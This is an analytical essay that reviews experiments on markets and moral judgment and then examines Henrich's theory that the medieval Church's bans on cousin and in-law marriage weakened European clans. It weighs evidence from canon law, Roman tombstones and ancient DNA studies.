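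The workers then answered one version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. When saving the five meant diverting the trolley towards one person, 83% of each group approved. When it meant pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, 47% of those on ordinary pay approved, but only 13% of those in tournaments. Chen and Reinhart conclude that competition strengthened people's commitment to moral rules over good consequences. Whether this change in moral reasoning is an improvement depends on one's view of the trolley problem.

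They also report that the effect reversed in richer countries, where tournaments made workers more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. They suggest that people used to competition see it as fair, while others find it upsetting, and that upset people tend to fall back on rules. This would fit the doux commerce debate, in which writers became more pessimistic about commerce as their countries grew richer.

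The evidence for a reversal is thin. Chen and Reinhart say that it also appears when they divide countries at $30,000 of income per person. But their simplest linear estimate implies that tournaments reduced approval by about 32 percentage points at $3,000 per person and by about 4 points at $46,000, roughly the American level at the time. The effect would reach zero only at around $70,000, so it seems to fade as income rises rather than reverse. And since more than four in five workers were American or Indian, the comparison between rich and poor countries is largely between the United States and India.

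Even the main result may be partly due to chance. In a separate group who typed only one paragraph before answering, about 23% approved of pushing the man off the bridge. Workers on ordinary pay were further from this figure than those in tournaments, and it is hard to see why typing a few more paragraphs at 10 cents each would double the share who approved.

### Prices as evidence of what people are worth

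Markets can also affect moral judgments without tempting anyone to do harm. In *Market Prices as a Moral Currency*, Enke (2026) asks why people tend to respect well-paid occupations more. He suggests that they want to respect those who contribute most to society, but can't easily compare, say, an engineer's contribution with a teacher's. Incomes are easy to compare, so people use them as evidence of contribution.

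Across 259 occupations, respect had a correlation of 0.31 with pay and 0.81 with how much people thought the occupation contributed. To test whether pay influences these judgments, Enke showed 1,258 people a low, middling or high wage for each occupation, chosen at random from what people in it actually earn. Seeing a high wage instead of a low one raised an occupation's rating for social contribution by about 2.6 points out of 100 if the work was relatively unfamiliar to most people, and by about 1.3 points if it was familiar. The effects in this survey are small, but people learn what others earn throughout their lives.

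Enke then set up a market in which three people each produced something that the other two needed. They did different tasks, such as moving sliders or following a dot with a cursor. An observer saw how much each person had worked and earned, and divided 100 points among them according to their contribution. Observers gave more points to people who earned more, even for the same amount of work. When all three did the same task, or when observers could see how long the work typically took, the influence of earnings fell by about half.

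The market here changed observers' beliefs about who contributes, though not necessarily how much they valued contribution. It would still influence any record of whom people respect.

### An hour in a market and a lifetime among markets

In Henrich's games and Rustagi's field study, people with more experience of markets treated strangers better. Even if the laboratory experiments had shown clearly that trading erodes morals, they wouldn't contradict these findings, because they address a different question.

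A laboratory market changes a person's situation for about an hour. The field studies compare people who have lived in different places or made a living in different ways, usually when they are not trading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a remote village give a stranger $30 out of $100 when they decide alone and $20 when they decide in a market, while people in a market town give $45 and $35. An experiment in either place would correctly show that markets make people $10 less generous, and a comparison of the two places would correctly show that townspeople are $15 more generous.

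The students in Bonn and Zurich had probably also spent most of their lives in market economies, whichever group they were in. If this had made them kinder or more selfish, it would have affected both groups equally, so the experiments could not have detected the effect.

The victims differ too. Merchants have a reputation with customers to protect, but the mouse and the leprosy patient aren't customers and can't respond to mistreatment by refusing to trade. Markets could therefore teach people to treat trading partners well while making it easier to ignore others affected by a trade. The Greenland results are some evidence against the second effect, since the market participants were also honest toward outsiders, but that experiment involved rolling a die, not trading.

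Short-run effects might build up over time. If traders wrongly conclude, as Ziegler and colleagues found, that other people don't care about the harm, they may stop objecting to it, and their children may grow up thinking it is normal. Or people may spend their whole lives setting their scruples aside at work and following them at home. Chen and Reinhart compare their experiment to priming, in which a brief cue affects what people do next, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts once someone leaves the market.

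## The medieval Church's marriage rules and the theory built on them

The medieval Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church, regulated marriage for more than a thousand years, and Henrich argues that its rules still affect how Europeans and their descendants treat strangers. In his theory, the rules broke up Europe's clans, so people had to deal more with non-relatives, and over the centuries they became more individualistic and trusting. If he is right, some of the values WEIRD people think of as their own come from decisions that bishops made for quite different reasons.

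### What the Church banned and encouraged

The Church's earliest marriage bans mostly concerned in-laws. In many societies a widow marries her late husband's brother, which keeps the two families allied. A synod (a meeting of bishops) in what is now Turkey banned this in 315, Henrich (2020) reports in *WEIRD Families*, a chapter of *The WEIRDest People in the World*. Bishops later banned marriage between cousins too, and kept widening the ban for five centuries.

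| Year | Who decided | Relatives covered by the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 506 | Synod of Agde, in what is now France | Second cousins and closer |
| About 600 | Pope Gregory I, for the newly converted English | First cousins and closer |
| 721 | Synod in Rome | Cousins, godmothers and anyone once married to a blood relative |
| 756 | Synod of Verbier | Third cousins and closer |
| 1003 | Synod of Diedenhofen, under the German king Henry II | Sixth cousins and closer |
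| 1059 | Pope Nicholas II | Sixth cousins and closer, now throughout the Western Church |
| 1215 | Fourth Lateran Council | Third cousins and closer |
| 1917 | Pope Benedict XV | Second cousins and closer |
| 1983 | Pope John Paul II | Only relatives closer than second cousins |

In practice, the rules on cousin marriage varied by time and place. The Roman emperor Theodosius banned marriage between first cousins in the 380s, but the Eastern emperor legalized it again soon after 400. In 409 the Western emperor began to allow dispensations, or official exemptions from the rule. Pope Gregory was lenient with the English because they were new converts. When the Lombards of Italy asked for similar treatment in the eighth century, the pope refused because they had been Christians for much longer.

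The Eastern Church, which had its centre in Constantinople and became the Orthodox Church, moved more slowly. It banned marriage between first cousins in 692 and between second cousins in the eighth century, but never between third cousins. Henrich thinks it also made less effort to enforce its rules.

Other rules affected who could inherit. If, as Henrich roughly estimates, a fifth of couples have no children and another fifth have only daughters, an estate that can pass only from father to son has about an 8% chance of doing so five times in a row. Families in many societies solve this problem by adopting an heir, or by letting a man take a second wife or divorce and remarry. According to Henrich, the Church opposed all of these.

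Before Christianity, powerful men in much of Europe could have secondary wives, whose sons might inherit if the main wife had none. Papal envoys who visited England in 786 found that this was still happening. The Church responded by treating children as illegitimate, and so unable to inherit, if their parents had no valid Christian marriage. That gave women and their families a good reason to refuse secondary marriages.

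The Church took longer to settle its position on divorce. Pedersen's *Introduction*, an overview of medieval marriage, notes that the same Synod of Agde allowed divorce after proven adultery. In the seventh century an archbishop of Canterbury allowed it in five situations, including desertion for five years, although an English synod in 673 had said that a man who left his wife could not remarry.

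The evidence on adoption is thinner. None of the councils Henrich lists banned it. He relies instead on the law codes of the Christian kingdoms, which had no procedure for giving an adopted child a new family's inheritance rights. English law had none until 1926.

The Church also required the bride and groom to consent, which made it harder for parents to arrange marriages, and it encouraged couples to set up their own households. It wanted weddings to be public, partly so that neighbours could point out if the couple were related. But from the twelfth century, canon law (the Church's law) recognised marriages made in secret.

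Finally, the Church promoted wills. In many kin groups a man could not leave his land to an outsider, because his brothers and cousins had a claim to it. Bishops favoured individual ownership and taught that rich people could improve their chances of heaven by leaving money to the poor through the Church. This teaching was so persuasive that a Visigothic king in Spain stopped widows with children or nephews from giving away more than a quarter of their estates.

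### How far the ban reached

Church lawyers measured kinship in degrees. Szuromi (2003), in *A Turning Point in the History of the General Councils*, explains that by 1215 they used the "German" method, which counts the generations from the common ancestor down the longer line. First cousins share grandparents, two generations back, so they are related in the second degree. Roman lawyers counted up one line and down the other, which puts first cousins in the fourth degree.

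The reach of a marriage ban depended heavily on how degrees of kinship were counted. A ban "to the seventh degree" covers sixth cousins by the German count but stops short of third cousins by the Roman count, which the Eastern Church used.

The table shows how many cousins you would have if every couple had two surviving children and nobody married a relative. Each of your parents would have one sibling, and each of those siblings would have two children, so you would have four first cousins. The number of cousins quadruples with each further degree, from first cousins to second cousins and so on.

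| Cousins | Degree (German count) | Degree (Roman count) | Number of cousins | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Third | 4 | 8 | 64 | 84 |
| Fourth | 5 | 10 | 256 | 340 |
| Fifth | 6 | 12 | 1,024 | 1,364 |
| Sixth | 7 | 14 | 4,096 | 5,460 |

Half of the 5,460 would be of the opposite sex, so the widest version of the ban removed 2,730 possible partners. Henrich estimates that the total could reach 10,000 relatives with the cousins' parents, children and surviving spouses included. In a district of scattered villages, that might be everyone a person was likely to meet.

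Hardly anyone could have applied this rule in full. Sixth cousins share an ancestor seven generations back, and few peasants could have named all 128 of their ancestors in that generation. The Synod of Ingelheim in 948 set a more realistic rule, banning marriage between relatives as far back as memory goes. In practice, the ban covered people whom someone remembered, or claimed to remember, as relatives.

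This made accusations of incest a convenient way to attack people and their marriages. Pedersen describes how Henry II used the charge to discredit a leading member of a rival faction, and Duggan (2014), in *The paradox of marriage law*, describes people attacking marriages on grounds of "real or imagined" kinship. *Harbingers of the future* argues that Pope Innocent III's experience of deciding such cases helped persuade him to change the law.

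In 1215 Innocent's Fourth Lateran Council reduced the ban from the seventh degree to the fourth, which cut the number of forbidden cousins in the example from 5,460 to 84. The council also stopped courts from accepting flimsy hearsay as evidence of kinship. In its decision (IntraText, *Lateran IV*), the council defended the change by pointing out that God himself had altered some Old Testament rules in the New. Duggan explains the underlying principle that rules made by people can change, unlike God's laws.

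### Goody and the Church's land

The anthropologist Jack Goody proposed an explanation for these rules in *The Development of the Family and Marriage in Europe* (1983). As the historians Brian Connolly, Hans Hummer and Sara McDougall summarise his argument in an article for the American Historical Association (2020), the Church widened its incest bans and discouraged remarriage and adoption, and as a result property that would have stayed in families went to the Church. A childless landowner who might once have adopted a nephew could now leave the land to a monastery.

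The Church became rich. Henrich reports that by 900 it owned about a third of the cultivated land in western Europe, and that bequests were by far its largest source of income. But this doesn't show that it made the marriage rules for money. Henrich reads Goody as arguing that it did, and he disagrees. Many churchmen sincerely believed that the forbidden marriages angered God, and some blamed a sixth-century plague on them. Henrich accepts that some leaders probably thought about money, and that rules which brought in land and worshippers were more likely to last.

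A wish to prevent inbreeding doesn't explain the rules either. It could explain a ban on marrying a first cousin, but not one on marrying a godmother or a brother's widow.

### Henrich's chain of causes

Henrich built on Goody and on the medieval historian Michael Mitterauer. He calls the whole set of rules the "Marriage and Family Program", although he says that for centuries nobody was following a coherent plan. His theory has four links.

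The theory's first claim is that the rules weakened clans. Clans maintained alliances by exchanging brides over several generations, and the bans on marrying cousins and in-laws prevented this. Families without sons died out, and wills let land pass out of the clan's control. Bishops meant to stop the forbidden marriages and welcomed the bequests. Frankish kings backed the rules with their own punishments and also gained from them, because noble families found it harder to form lasting alliances.

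Smaller households followed. On the great estates of the Frankish empire, couples who needed more workers hired teenagers from other households, whereas earlier they might have called on relatives. Surveys of these estates show that by about 1000, peasant couples lived with two to four children. The Church encouraged couples to set up their own households, but Henrich doubts that anyone foresaw how this would affect society as a whole.

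People then needed something to replace the clan. A weaver who broke an arm could no longer count on cousins for food, but might get help from a guild, an association of people in the same trade. Europeans moved to towns and joined guilds, monasteries and universities, where they worked and traded with people they weren't related to, a change Henrich thinks nobody planned.

The last link is psychological. Someone who has to find their own partners, employers and customers benefits from standing out as an individual and from being known to treat strangers fairly. As more people lived this way, they came to value independence and to trust people they didn't know. This was also accidental. Henrich calls the whole outcome "a fluke" in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* (2022), a reply to critics of the book.

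He adds that the process reinforced itself, because markets and towns then weakened kinship further. The effects of markets described in earlier sections may therefore be a later stage of the same process, which makes it difficult to separate the influence of markets from that of the Church.

Some people think the Church acted more deliberately. *The Medieval Sources of the West's Peculiar Psychology and Particular Prosperity*, a review in Church Life Journal, argues that breaking up the pagan social order was part of the Church's mission from the start. In Scientific American's *Western Individualism Arose from Incest Taboo*, Jonathan Schulz, an economist who works with Henrich, says that people are easier to convert once their ancestral gods are gone, and that those gods depended on lineages. Around the early fifth century, Augustine of Hippo gave a social argument for banning cousin marriage.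 If you marry your cousin, your uncle is also your father-in-law, and you have one relative where you could have had two, so marrying outside the family gives people more ties.

Henrich replies that nobody cited Augustine's argument when making the rules. In any case, Augustine wanted people to have more relatives, while Henrich's theory is about people who could rely on fewer.

The Church's motives also affect how much we can learn from this history. If bishops adopted the rules for odd theological reasons, the rules are a little like a natural experiment, because they did not simply reflect changes already under way in family life. But if the Church banned cousin marriage because people were already leaving their clans, the rules may have been a result of that change rather than its cause.

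### Did people obey?

In 2019, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, including Henrich, tested the theory statistically in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*. Connolly, Hummer and McDougall replied in an article that no Church in the early Middle Ages was powerful enough to impose such a change, and that there is no evidence that ordinary people stopped marrying their relatives. Historians can trace mainly royal and noble marriages, and marriage to close kin seems to have remained widespread among those families.

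Henrich admits that he has no medieval statistics on cousin marriage, but he argues that the rules must have mattered because people fought them. The Lombards asked for exemptions, and the pope excommunicated the future William the Conqueror for marrying a distant cousin. Excommunication was a serious punishment, since other Christians were not allowed to employ an excommunicated person and could ignore any debts owed to that person. William and his wife each built an abbey to have their excommunication lifted.

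Between 511 and 627, 13 of 17 Church councils in the Frankish kingdoms dealt with incestuous marriage. This is good evidence that the bishops cared about the issue and were not just writing down existing custom. But it does little to show that people obeyed them, since the bishops would have had less need to repeat rules that people were following.

Henrich's better evidence comes from language. The "in-law" in "sister-in-law" refers to canon law, under which a brother's wife counted as a sister. German changed in a similar way. Its old word for a mother-in-law, *Swigar*, was unrelated to the word for "mother", but the modern one, *Schwiegermutter*, contains it. Yiddish, whose Jewish speakers did not live under canon law, split off from German in the Middle Ages and kept the older kind of word.

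This clever comparison makes it likely that the Church changed how Christians thought about in-laws, but it doesn't show that they stopped marrying cousins. Words may also be a poor guide to how families lived. Pedersen writes that by 1500 Jews in Europe, like Christians, normally lived in voluntary, lifelong and monogamous marriages, so Jewish families had come to resemble Christian ones in important ways while their words for in-laws stayed the same.

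The dates are also awkward for the theory. Many early European languages had separate words for different kinds of uncle and cousin, as languages often do where kinship is intensive. Henrich says that the ancestors of French, Spanish and Italian lost these distinctions around 700, and that such words usually change a few centuries after family life does. That would date the change in family life to around 400 or 500, before the bishops at Agde banned cousin marriage.

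### Exemptions, ranks and regions

People could often get permission to break the rules. According to Duggan, popes granted temporary exemptions to Greenland, Sweden and part of Croatia, and let some bishops allow existing marriages to stand. In Iceland, payments from relatives who wanted to marry each other funded the country's only paid political office. After 1215, Icelandic cousins could marry if they gave up a tenth of their property.

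Henrich argues that these payments show the rules had force, because people wouldn't pay to escape a rule they could ignore. That seems right, but it also means that the ban worked more like a tax for people with money, and a 10% tax would deter only some couples.

Henrich suspects that the rules most affected people in the middle, who were prosperous enough for the Church to notice but not powerful enough to bribe their way out. The elite held out longest. In 802 Charlemagne ordered priests and elders to check whether couples were related before they married, but he himself had ten known wives and secondary wives. Henrich's view answers the historians' point about noble families, since he never expected them to change first. But it also makes the theory depend most on people whose marriages left almost no records.

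Enforcement also varied between regions. *The Medieval Church and Western European Marriage Patterns*, an economic historian's post on Broadstreet, describes Charles Donahue's study of marriage cases in five Church courts in the later Middle Ages. In Canterbury, York and Ely, individuals brought most of the cases to get something for themselves, such as recognition of a secret marriage. In Paris and Cambrai, the courts mostly prosecuted people, often to enforce an engagement that parents had arranged. The post objects that the theory relies on what laws required and on broad correlations, without showing how the laws changed behaviour.

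Donahue studied the rules on consent, not the ban on cousin marriage, and his records begin centuries after the changes Henrich describes. They are still a problem for Henrich's claim that the requirement of consent weakened parents' control over marriage. Paris and Cambrai lay in the old Frankish heartland, where Henrich thinks the Church's rules were especially strong, yet courts there were helping parents get their way.

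Henrich expects differences between regions and uses them as evidence. Ireland became Christian before the Western Church had developed most of its marriage rules, and Irish clans went on running monasteries as family property for centuries. Southern Italy, parts of which had Muslim or Byzantine rulers, came under the rules later and less firmly than the north, and cousin marriage was still more common there in the twentieth century. These cases fit the theory, but they differ in how strong the Western Church was or how early it arrived. The courts Donahue studied show that the same law could also work very differently in places where the Church was well established.

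### Old scholarship and other causes

Connolly, Hummer and McDougall also complain that Schulz and colleagues depend too much on Goody, whose model they call "unworkable", and that they misuse the work of Karl Ubl, a leading historian of the incest laws, to support Goody. Tanner Greer defends the team in *Historians, Fear Not the Psychologists*, published on The Scholar's Stage. He counted 242 sources in an early version of the study and judged that historians had written 43 of them. He also points out that the central idea came from Mitterauer, a medievalist.

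Greer's count disproves some critics' claim on Twitter that the team had not read any history. It doesn't show that the team read Ubl correctly, and Greer says that medievalists have not generally accepted Mitterauer's view of the family. The historians' complaint about old sources also has some merit, since Henrich's list of councils and laws draws mainly on two works, Ubl's 2008 book and an 1875 dictionary of Christian antiquities.

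Pedersen and Henrich disagree more deeply about what else was changing. Pedersen agrees that European families became more alike between the sixth and tenth centuries, but he attributes this mainly to the spread of Christian ideas about equality and the replacement of slavery by serfdom. A rich Roman's household could include hundreds of people, most of whom had no right to marry. When slaves became serfs with their own plots of land, they could marry and form small households, whatever the rules about marrying cousins. Pedersen also says that the Church took firm control of marriage law only between the eleventh and early thirteenth centuries, while Henrich thinks it had already largely reshaped English kinship by about 1000.

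Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, ask whether the Church made people WEIRD or WEIRD people shaped the Church. Henrich replies that markets, cities and wealth cannot have started the process, because early medieval Europe was poorer and less urban than China or the Islamic world, where clans stayed strong. This is a good argument against those three causes, but it doesn't address Pedersen's point about slavery. Henrich also cites the Mormons in nineteenth-century America, who took up polygyny after their prophet announced a revelation. This shows that a religion can change how people marry, but the Mormons were a small, committed group who had chosen to join, while the medieval Church was dealing with most of a continent.

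We can't tell from today's low rates of cousin marriage how many medieval couples obeyed the Church's ban, because much of the decline must have happened in the last two centuries, when people were moving to cities and learning about heredity. Many Protestant societies dropped the ban after the Reformation. Connolly, Hummer and McDougall report that marriages between cousins were very common in Europe from 1750 to 1850, and that by some estimates up to a tenth of marriages between white people in the American South before the Civil War were between first or second cousins. The rate in Britain and the United States is now about 0.2%.

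## Were European families built on clans before the Church acted?

Whether medieval couples obeyed the ban on cousin marriage matters much less if few would have married a cousin anyway. Henrich's theory requires that Europe had clans for the Church to break up, and Goody thought it did. He argued that until about 300 Europeans normally married close relatives, and a man had a duty to marry his brother's widow. Christian Europe then turned against both customs. In *Cousins and widows, adoptees and concubines*, a chapter of his 1983 book, he added that the new rules came neither from the Bible nor from Greece and Rome, since all of those societies had followed the older "Mediterranean" customs. If so, the Church is the obvious source of the change.

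### Roman tombstones

The historians Brent Shaw and Richard Saller challenged this picture in 1984. Thonemann describes their evidence in *Close-Kin Marriage in Roman Anatolia*. They studied the family trees of Roman senators from the first four centuries AD and found few or no marriages between close relatives. For people of lower rank, they used several thousand Latin epitaphs from the western provinces. Roman children took their father's family name, so the children of two brothers would normally share one, but very few of the married couples in the epitaphs did.

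Thonemann calls the evidence from epitaphs "rather fragile". Only first cousins whose fathers are brothers automatically share a family name, so a test based on shared family names misses most kinds of cousin marriage. It also misses everyone too poor to afford an inscription. The test can also mistake unrelated couples for cousins, since freed slaves usually took their former owner's name and two people freed by the same owner could marry.

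Shaw and Saller also argued that Romans had little to gain from marrying cousins. Families often use cousin marriage to keep their land together, but Roman dowries were fairly modest and aristocrats' estates were already scattered. Some historians still disagree and think emperors banned close-kin marriage because people in the West were practising it.

Saller and Shaw also counted whom Romans commemorated. Grandparents, uncles, cousins and other extended family make up 5% or less of the family ties on Latin tombstones, according to Laes in *Patrueles as cousins in Latin inscriptions*. Only 17 usable inscriptions in a corpus of about 250,000 use the Latin word for a cousin through the father's brother. Another historian, Dale Martin, counted stones instead of ties and found extended family considerably more often. By his method, a stone that names a wife, three children and an uncle counts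 as a stone with extended family, even though only one of its five ties is extended. Tombstones also may not show how much people relied on extended family, since someone who relied heavily on a cousin might still leave the tombstone to their children.

Neither count covers the people who matter most here, the free peasants of the provinces. Saller (1991), in *European family history and Roman law*, points out that these peasants made up most of the provincial population and married according to local custom. He says it is "far from clear" what the Church changed for them.

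Goody's picture fits the eastern empire much better. Thonemann reports that close relatives married each other at every level of society in Roman Egypt, and that marriage between first cousins seems to have been quite normal in the Syrian city of Palmyra. In the early third century, Licinnia Flavilla had her family tree carved on a mausoleum at Oinoanda, in what is now south-western Turkey. The tree directly records thirty marriages, at least eight of them between close relatives. In one branch, four men in three generations married their father's brother's daughter.

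This regional difference is a problem for Henrich's explanation. He thinks the Eastern Church had less effect on families because its rules were narrower and it enforced them less. If cousin marriage was already rarer in the Latin West, part of the gap between East and West is older than the rules. Henrich recognizes that Rome complicates the story, and writes that early Roman law banned marriage between close cousins but the law of the empire allowed it without any stigma. However, Shaw and Saller were asking whether Romans actually married their cousins, which can't be settled by showing that the law allowed it.

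### Two villages in southern Germany

DNA can provide evidence about peasants who left no inscriptions. Blöcher, Vallini and colleagues (2026), in *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce*, sequenced 258 ancient genomes, mostly from southern Germany, and compared them with about 2,900 others. Their evidence on families comes mainly from two cemeteries of small farming communities on former Roman land: Altheim in Bavaria, with 112 people, and Büttelborn near Darmstadt, with 40.

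Researchers rebuild a family tree by first measuring how much DNA each pair of people shares. A parent and child share half, as do full siblings on average, while half-siblings share about a quarter. A parent and child match on one of their two copies at every point in the genome. Full siblings match on both copies in some places and on neither in others, so researchers can use software to distinguish the two relationships.

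DNA alone can't show which of two people is the parent, and it doesn't reliably show whether two men are half-brothers or a grandfather and grandson. The team therefore wrote a program that uses radiocarbon dates, grave goods, age at death and the person's relatives to estimate when each person was born and died. They could also add people whose graves haven't been found, such as the parents of full siblings buried in the cemetery.

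A person's DNA can show whether their parents were related. Everyone has two copies of the genome, one from each parent. If the parents share an ancestor, the child may inherit the same stretch of that ancestor's DNA from both, so that the two copies match there. DNA is broken up and recombined in every generation, so these stretches are longest when the shared ancestor is recent. On average they cover about a sixteenth of the genome in a child of first cousins, and a sixty-fourth in a child of second cousins.

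Blöcher and colleagues found almost no long stretches of this kind. They also compared partners with each other and found no long stretches in common, which rules out any relationship closer than the sixth degree. Geneticists, who count degrees differently from both Church and Roman lawyers, put first cousins in the third degree and second cousins in the fifth. So none of these partners were second cousins or closer, and the ban at Agde in 506 went only as far as second cousins.

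The comparison between partners needs DNA from both, so it probably covers only a few couples. The team could measure the distance between graves for only six couples at Altheim. The test on children covers more marriages because it needs only the child's DNA, but a child of second cousins can easily have no long identical stretch of DNA. The evidence that first cousins did not marry is therefore stronger than the evidence that second cousins did not.

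Villagers would have had to make some effort to avoid choosing relatives as partners. The team estimates that each settlement had at most about 70 people per generation. In the earlier example, where every couple had two surviving children, each person had 20 first and second cousins, ten of them of the opposite sex. If they all lived in one village of 70, more than a quarter of the possible partners would be cousins. Many cousins would have lived elsewhere, and newcomers widened the choice after about 470. But partners who had both grown up at Altheim were unrelated too, so people there probably kept track of their relatives.

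#### Widows, widowers and sons

The team identified 68 probable couples who had children only with each other. Three men and two women had children with more than one partner, and the dates allow all five to have had their partners one after another. About a quarter of children at Altheim had lost a parent by the age of ten, so many widows and widowers could have started second families, but surprisingly few seem to have done so.

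Five is probably an undercount, because the team estimates that it sampled only 38% of the community at Altheim. Suppose a man had one child with each of two wives, and each child had a 38% chance of being in the sample. There would be a 14% chance of finding both children and a 47% chance of finding only one, which would make the man look monogamous. Men with larger families would be easier to detect, and Blöcher and colleagues think they would have noticed if second families had been common. That seems right, but the data can't show whether remarriage was uncommon or very rare.

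They also found no levirate unions, in which a widow has children with her late husband's brother or another of his male relatives. This evidence is limited, because only two women had children with more than one man and so could have shown the practice.

The evidence about clans is mixed. Close relatives lay near each other in both cemeteries, and at Büttelborn a father, mother and three children had their own circle of graves, apart from an aunt and more distant cousins. Women usually moved to their husband's community, and the men at Altheim were about six times as closely related to each other as the women were. Family lines continued through sons in 29 cases and through daughters in 11. But the men had many different Y chromosomes. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons, so a strict male-line clan would have filled the cemetery with men who had the same one.

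Blöcher and colleagues conclude that people lived in small families within a wider network of relatives. AlphaGalileo's *After Rome*, the press release for the study, describes "nuclear families rather than extended clans". That slightly oversimplifies the evidence from Büttelborn, where five generations of men from one family lay buried in a tight cluster.

### Rome or Christianity?

Blöcher and colleagues think these families were continuing late Roman customs. Daughters could inherit under Roman law, especially if there were no sons, and Roman writers praised lifelong marriage before most Romans were Christian. Relying partly on Shaw and Saller, Blöcher and colleagues say Christianity "reinforced earlier social trends". Nature Asia's *Genomics* (2026), the journal's press summary, instead attributes the small families and lifelong monogamy to the rise of Christianity.

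The dates support the paper's reading. The first burials at Altheim date from about 414, and the number of identified people alive at once peaked around 550. That is less than fifty years after the bishops met at Agde, and only about ten years after the area came under Frankish influence. Henrich argues that the Church weakened kin groups over centuries. That process should have barely begun by then, yet these peasants already married much as he would expect their descendants to.

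But Christianity had reached this society. Some graves in the region have Christian symbols by the end of the fifth century, and Theodosius had banned marriage between first cousins in the 380s. For the years before 470, the team could identify fewer than twenty people alive at Altheim at any one time, directly or through their relatives, which is too few to show whether marriage changed as Christianity spread. So the study shows that small, monogamous families came early, but it can't cleanly separate Roman influence from Christian influence.

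### Avoiding cousins without the Church

One way to separate them is to look at people who were neither Roman nor Christian. The Avars arrived in central Europe from Asia in 567 or 568 and ruled much of the region until about 800. In *Ancient DNA reveals reproductive barrier despite shared Avar-period culture*, Wang, Tobias and colleagues (2025) analysed DNA from 722 people of the seventh and eighth centuries, mainly from two cemeteries south of Vienna, and rebuilt family trees of up to six generations.

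| | Altheim and Büttelborn | Avar-period cemeteries |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage between close relatives | None found | None found |
| People with children by several partners | Five | More common |
| Widows with children by a husband's kinsman | None found | Some |
| Who usually moved on marriage | Women | Women |
| Descent | Mostly through sons, sometimes daughters | Through the male line |

The Avar-period communities avoided marrying relatives as carefully as the German villagers did, but in other ways their kinship looks much more intensive. To explain how the two can go together, the historian Walter Pohl, who worked on the Avar study, notes in *What can archaeogenetics contribute to historical research on kinship and relatedness?* (2023) that Turkic and Chinese societies banned marriage within the male-line clan, for up to six generations. Under such a rule, people avoid marrying many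 of their cousins because they belong to the same clan. The lack of cousin marriage at Altheim is therefore poor evidence that clans were absent.

Blöcher and colleagues cite genetic research showing that people in Iron Age Britain also avoided incest, before either Roman rule or the Church. In one community in south-west England, husbands moved in with their wives' families, so avoiding incest doesn't require one particular family system.

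Cousin marriage may have been uncommon in most of the ancient world. Max Planck Society's *Prehistoric humans rarely mated with their cousins* describes a survey of 1,785 genomes from the last 45,000 years. Only 54 people, or 3%, had the long identical stretches of DNA typical of cousins' children. These people did not cluster in any place or period. Today, more than one marriage in ten worldwide is between first or second cousins. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because many children of second cousins would not have stood out in ancient DNA. The ancient samples also come from scattered sites and could easily miss a region like Lykia, where Oinoanda stood.

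Still, if cousin marriage was rare in most places, the ban on it would have changed little for many Europeans, at least until the Church extended it to more distant cousins. The Church's rules on in-laws may have mattered more. The Avar-period cemeteries show that some of Europe's non-Christian peoples practiced the levirate, in which a man marries his brother's widow, and bishops had started to condemn such marriages long before they condemned cousin marriage.

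### What a family tree leaves out

A clan can be strong even if nobody in it marries a cousin. Its members may own land together, avenge each other's deaths or refuse to testify against each other, and none of this affects their DNA. A couple with their own circle of graves at Büttelborn may still have needed an uncle's permission to sell a field.

Pohl warns against treating biological relatives as a family and everyone else as outsiders. A wife with no children in the cemetery appears in the genetic family tree as a stranger. Geneticists can't tell a legal marriage from an affair, and they may miss ties that mattered to people, such as adoption and godparenthood. Even two people in the same grave may not be family, as Killgrove (2026) reports in *Medieval babies and adults buried together in Sweden were not related*. That finding calls for caution about Blöcher and colleagues' assumption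 that people buried near each other had been close in life.

Pohl also warns against sorting family trees into tidy clans. Even in the Avar period, people often had links to more than one male line, and it may not always have been clear which clan someone belonged to. He points out that nobles and kings in continental western Europe took little interest in their exact male ancestry in the sixth to eighth centuries, although genealogies are well attested in Britain and Ireland. Arab scholars of the ninth and tenth centuries, by contrast, compiled huge genealogies that in theory connected every Arab to every other. This suggests that male lineages mattered less on the Continent, but the evidence concerns rulers rather than villagers and comes from kingdoms that were already Christian.

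The location of the German cemeteries also limits what we can learn from them. They lie along a frontier that Rome had ruled for centuries, and many people moved when that rule collapsed. Around 470, about 35% of people at Altheim had grown up elsewhere, according to chemical traces in their remains. Migrants often leave relatives behind, so their families may look small for reasons unrelated to Roman or Christian ideals. Blöcher and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether other parts of the old frontier were similar. We can learn even less from their results about Ireland, Saxony or Scandinavia, which Rome never ruled.

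### The version that survives

Goody's claim that the Church overturned a general European habit of marrying close relatives looks wrong for the Latin West. A more modest version could still be true. Many Roman provincials may already have married outside the family and lived in small households. The Church may then have made these customs stricter, kept them going after the empire fell, and taken them to peoples beyond the frontier who had stronger clans.

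Pohl gives this version some support. He thinks the Church's rules arguably loosened kin groups. He also disagrees with the historians who doubt that the Church could impose its rules, and says it enforced the incest ban quite regularly on rulers and nobles who resisted.

But in this version the Church's rules are less like a natural experiment, since they partly followed a change already under way. The places that spent longest under the Western Church were also often former Roman provinces, so if people there think differently today, the empire may be part of the reason.

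The best test would be to use DNA from cemeteries to compare families before and after conversion in places Rome never ruled. If people there had male-line clans and the levirate, and lost both within a few generations of becoming Christian, that would be strong evidence for Henrich's argument. Suitable cemeteries from before conversion may be hard to find, because many pagan communities cremated their dead, which destroys the DNA.

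## Does exposure to the medieval Church predict psychology today?

Without such cemeteries, the main evidence for the Church's lasting influence comes from people alive today. Schulz and colleagues reasoned that if Henrich's theory is right, populations that spent longer under the Western Church should now have looser kinship and be more individualistic, less conformist and fairer towards strangers. In their 2019 study, they compare countries, then regions within European countries, then immigrants' children who grew up in the same country. They admit that history offers no decisive natural experiment, so the strength of their evidence depends heavily on which other explanations each comparison rules out.

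### Centuries under the Church

A country's Church exposure is the average number of centuries before 1500 that its people's ancestors lived under the medieval Western or Eastern Church. If half of a country's people descend from a place with 900 years of exposure and the other half from a place with none, the country scores 450 years. Because the measure follows ancestry, Canada and Argentina can have medieval exposure. Schulz and colleagues stop at 1500 because the Church was most zealous about marriage before then, and because they can use estimates of later migration to trace where today's populations came from.

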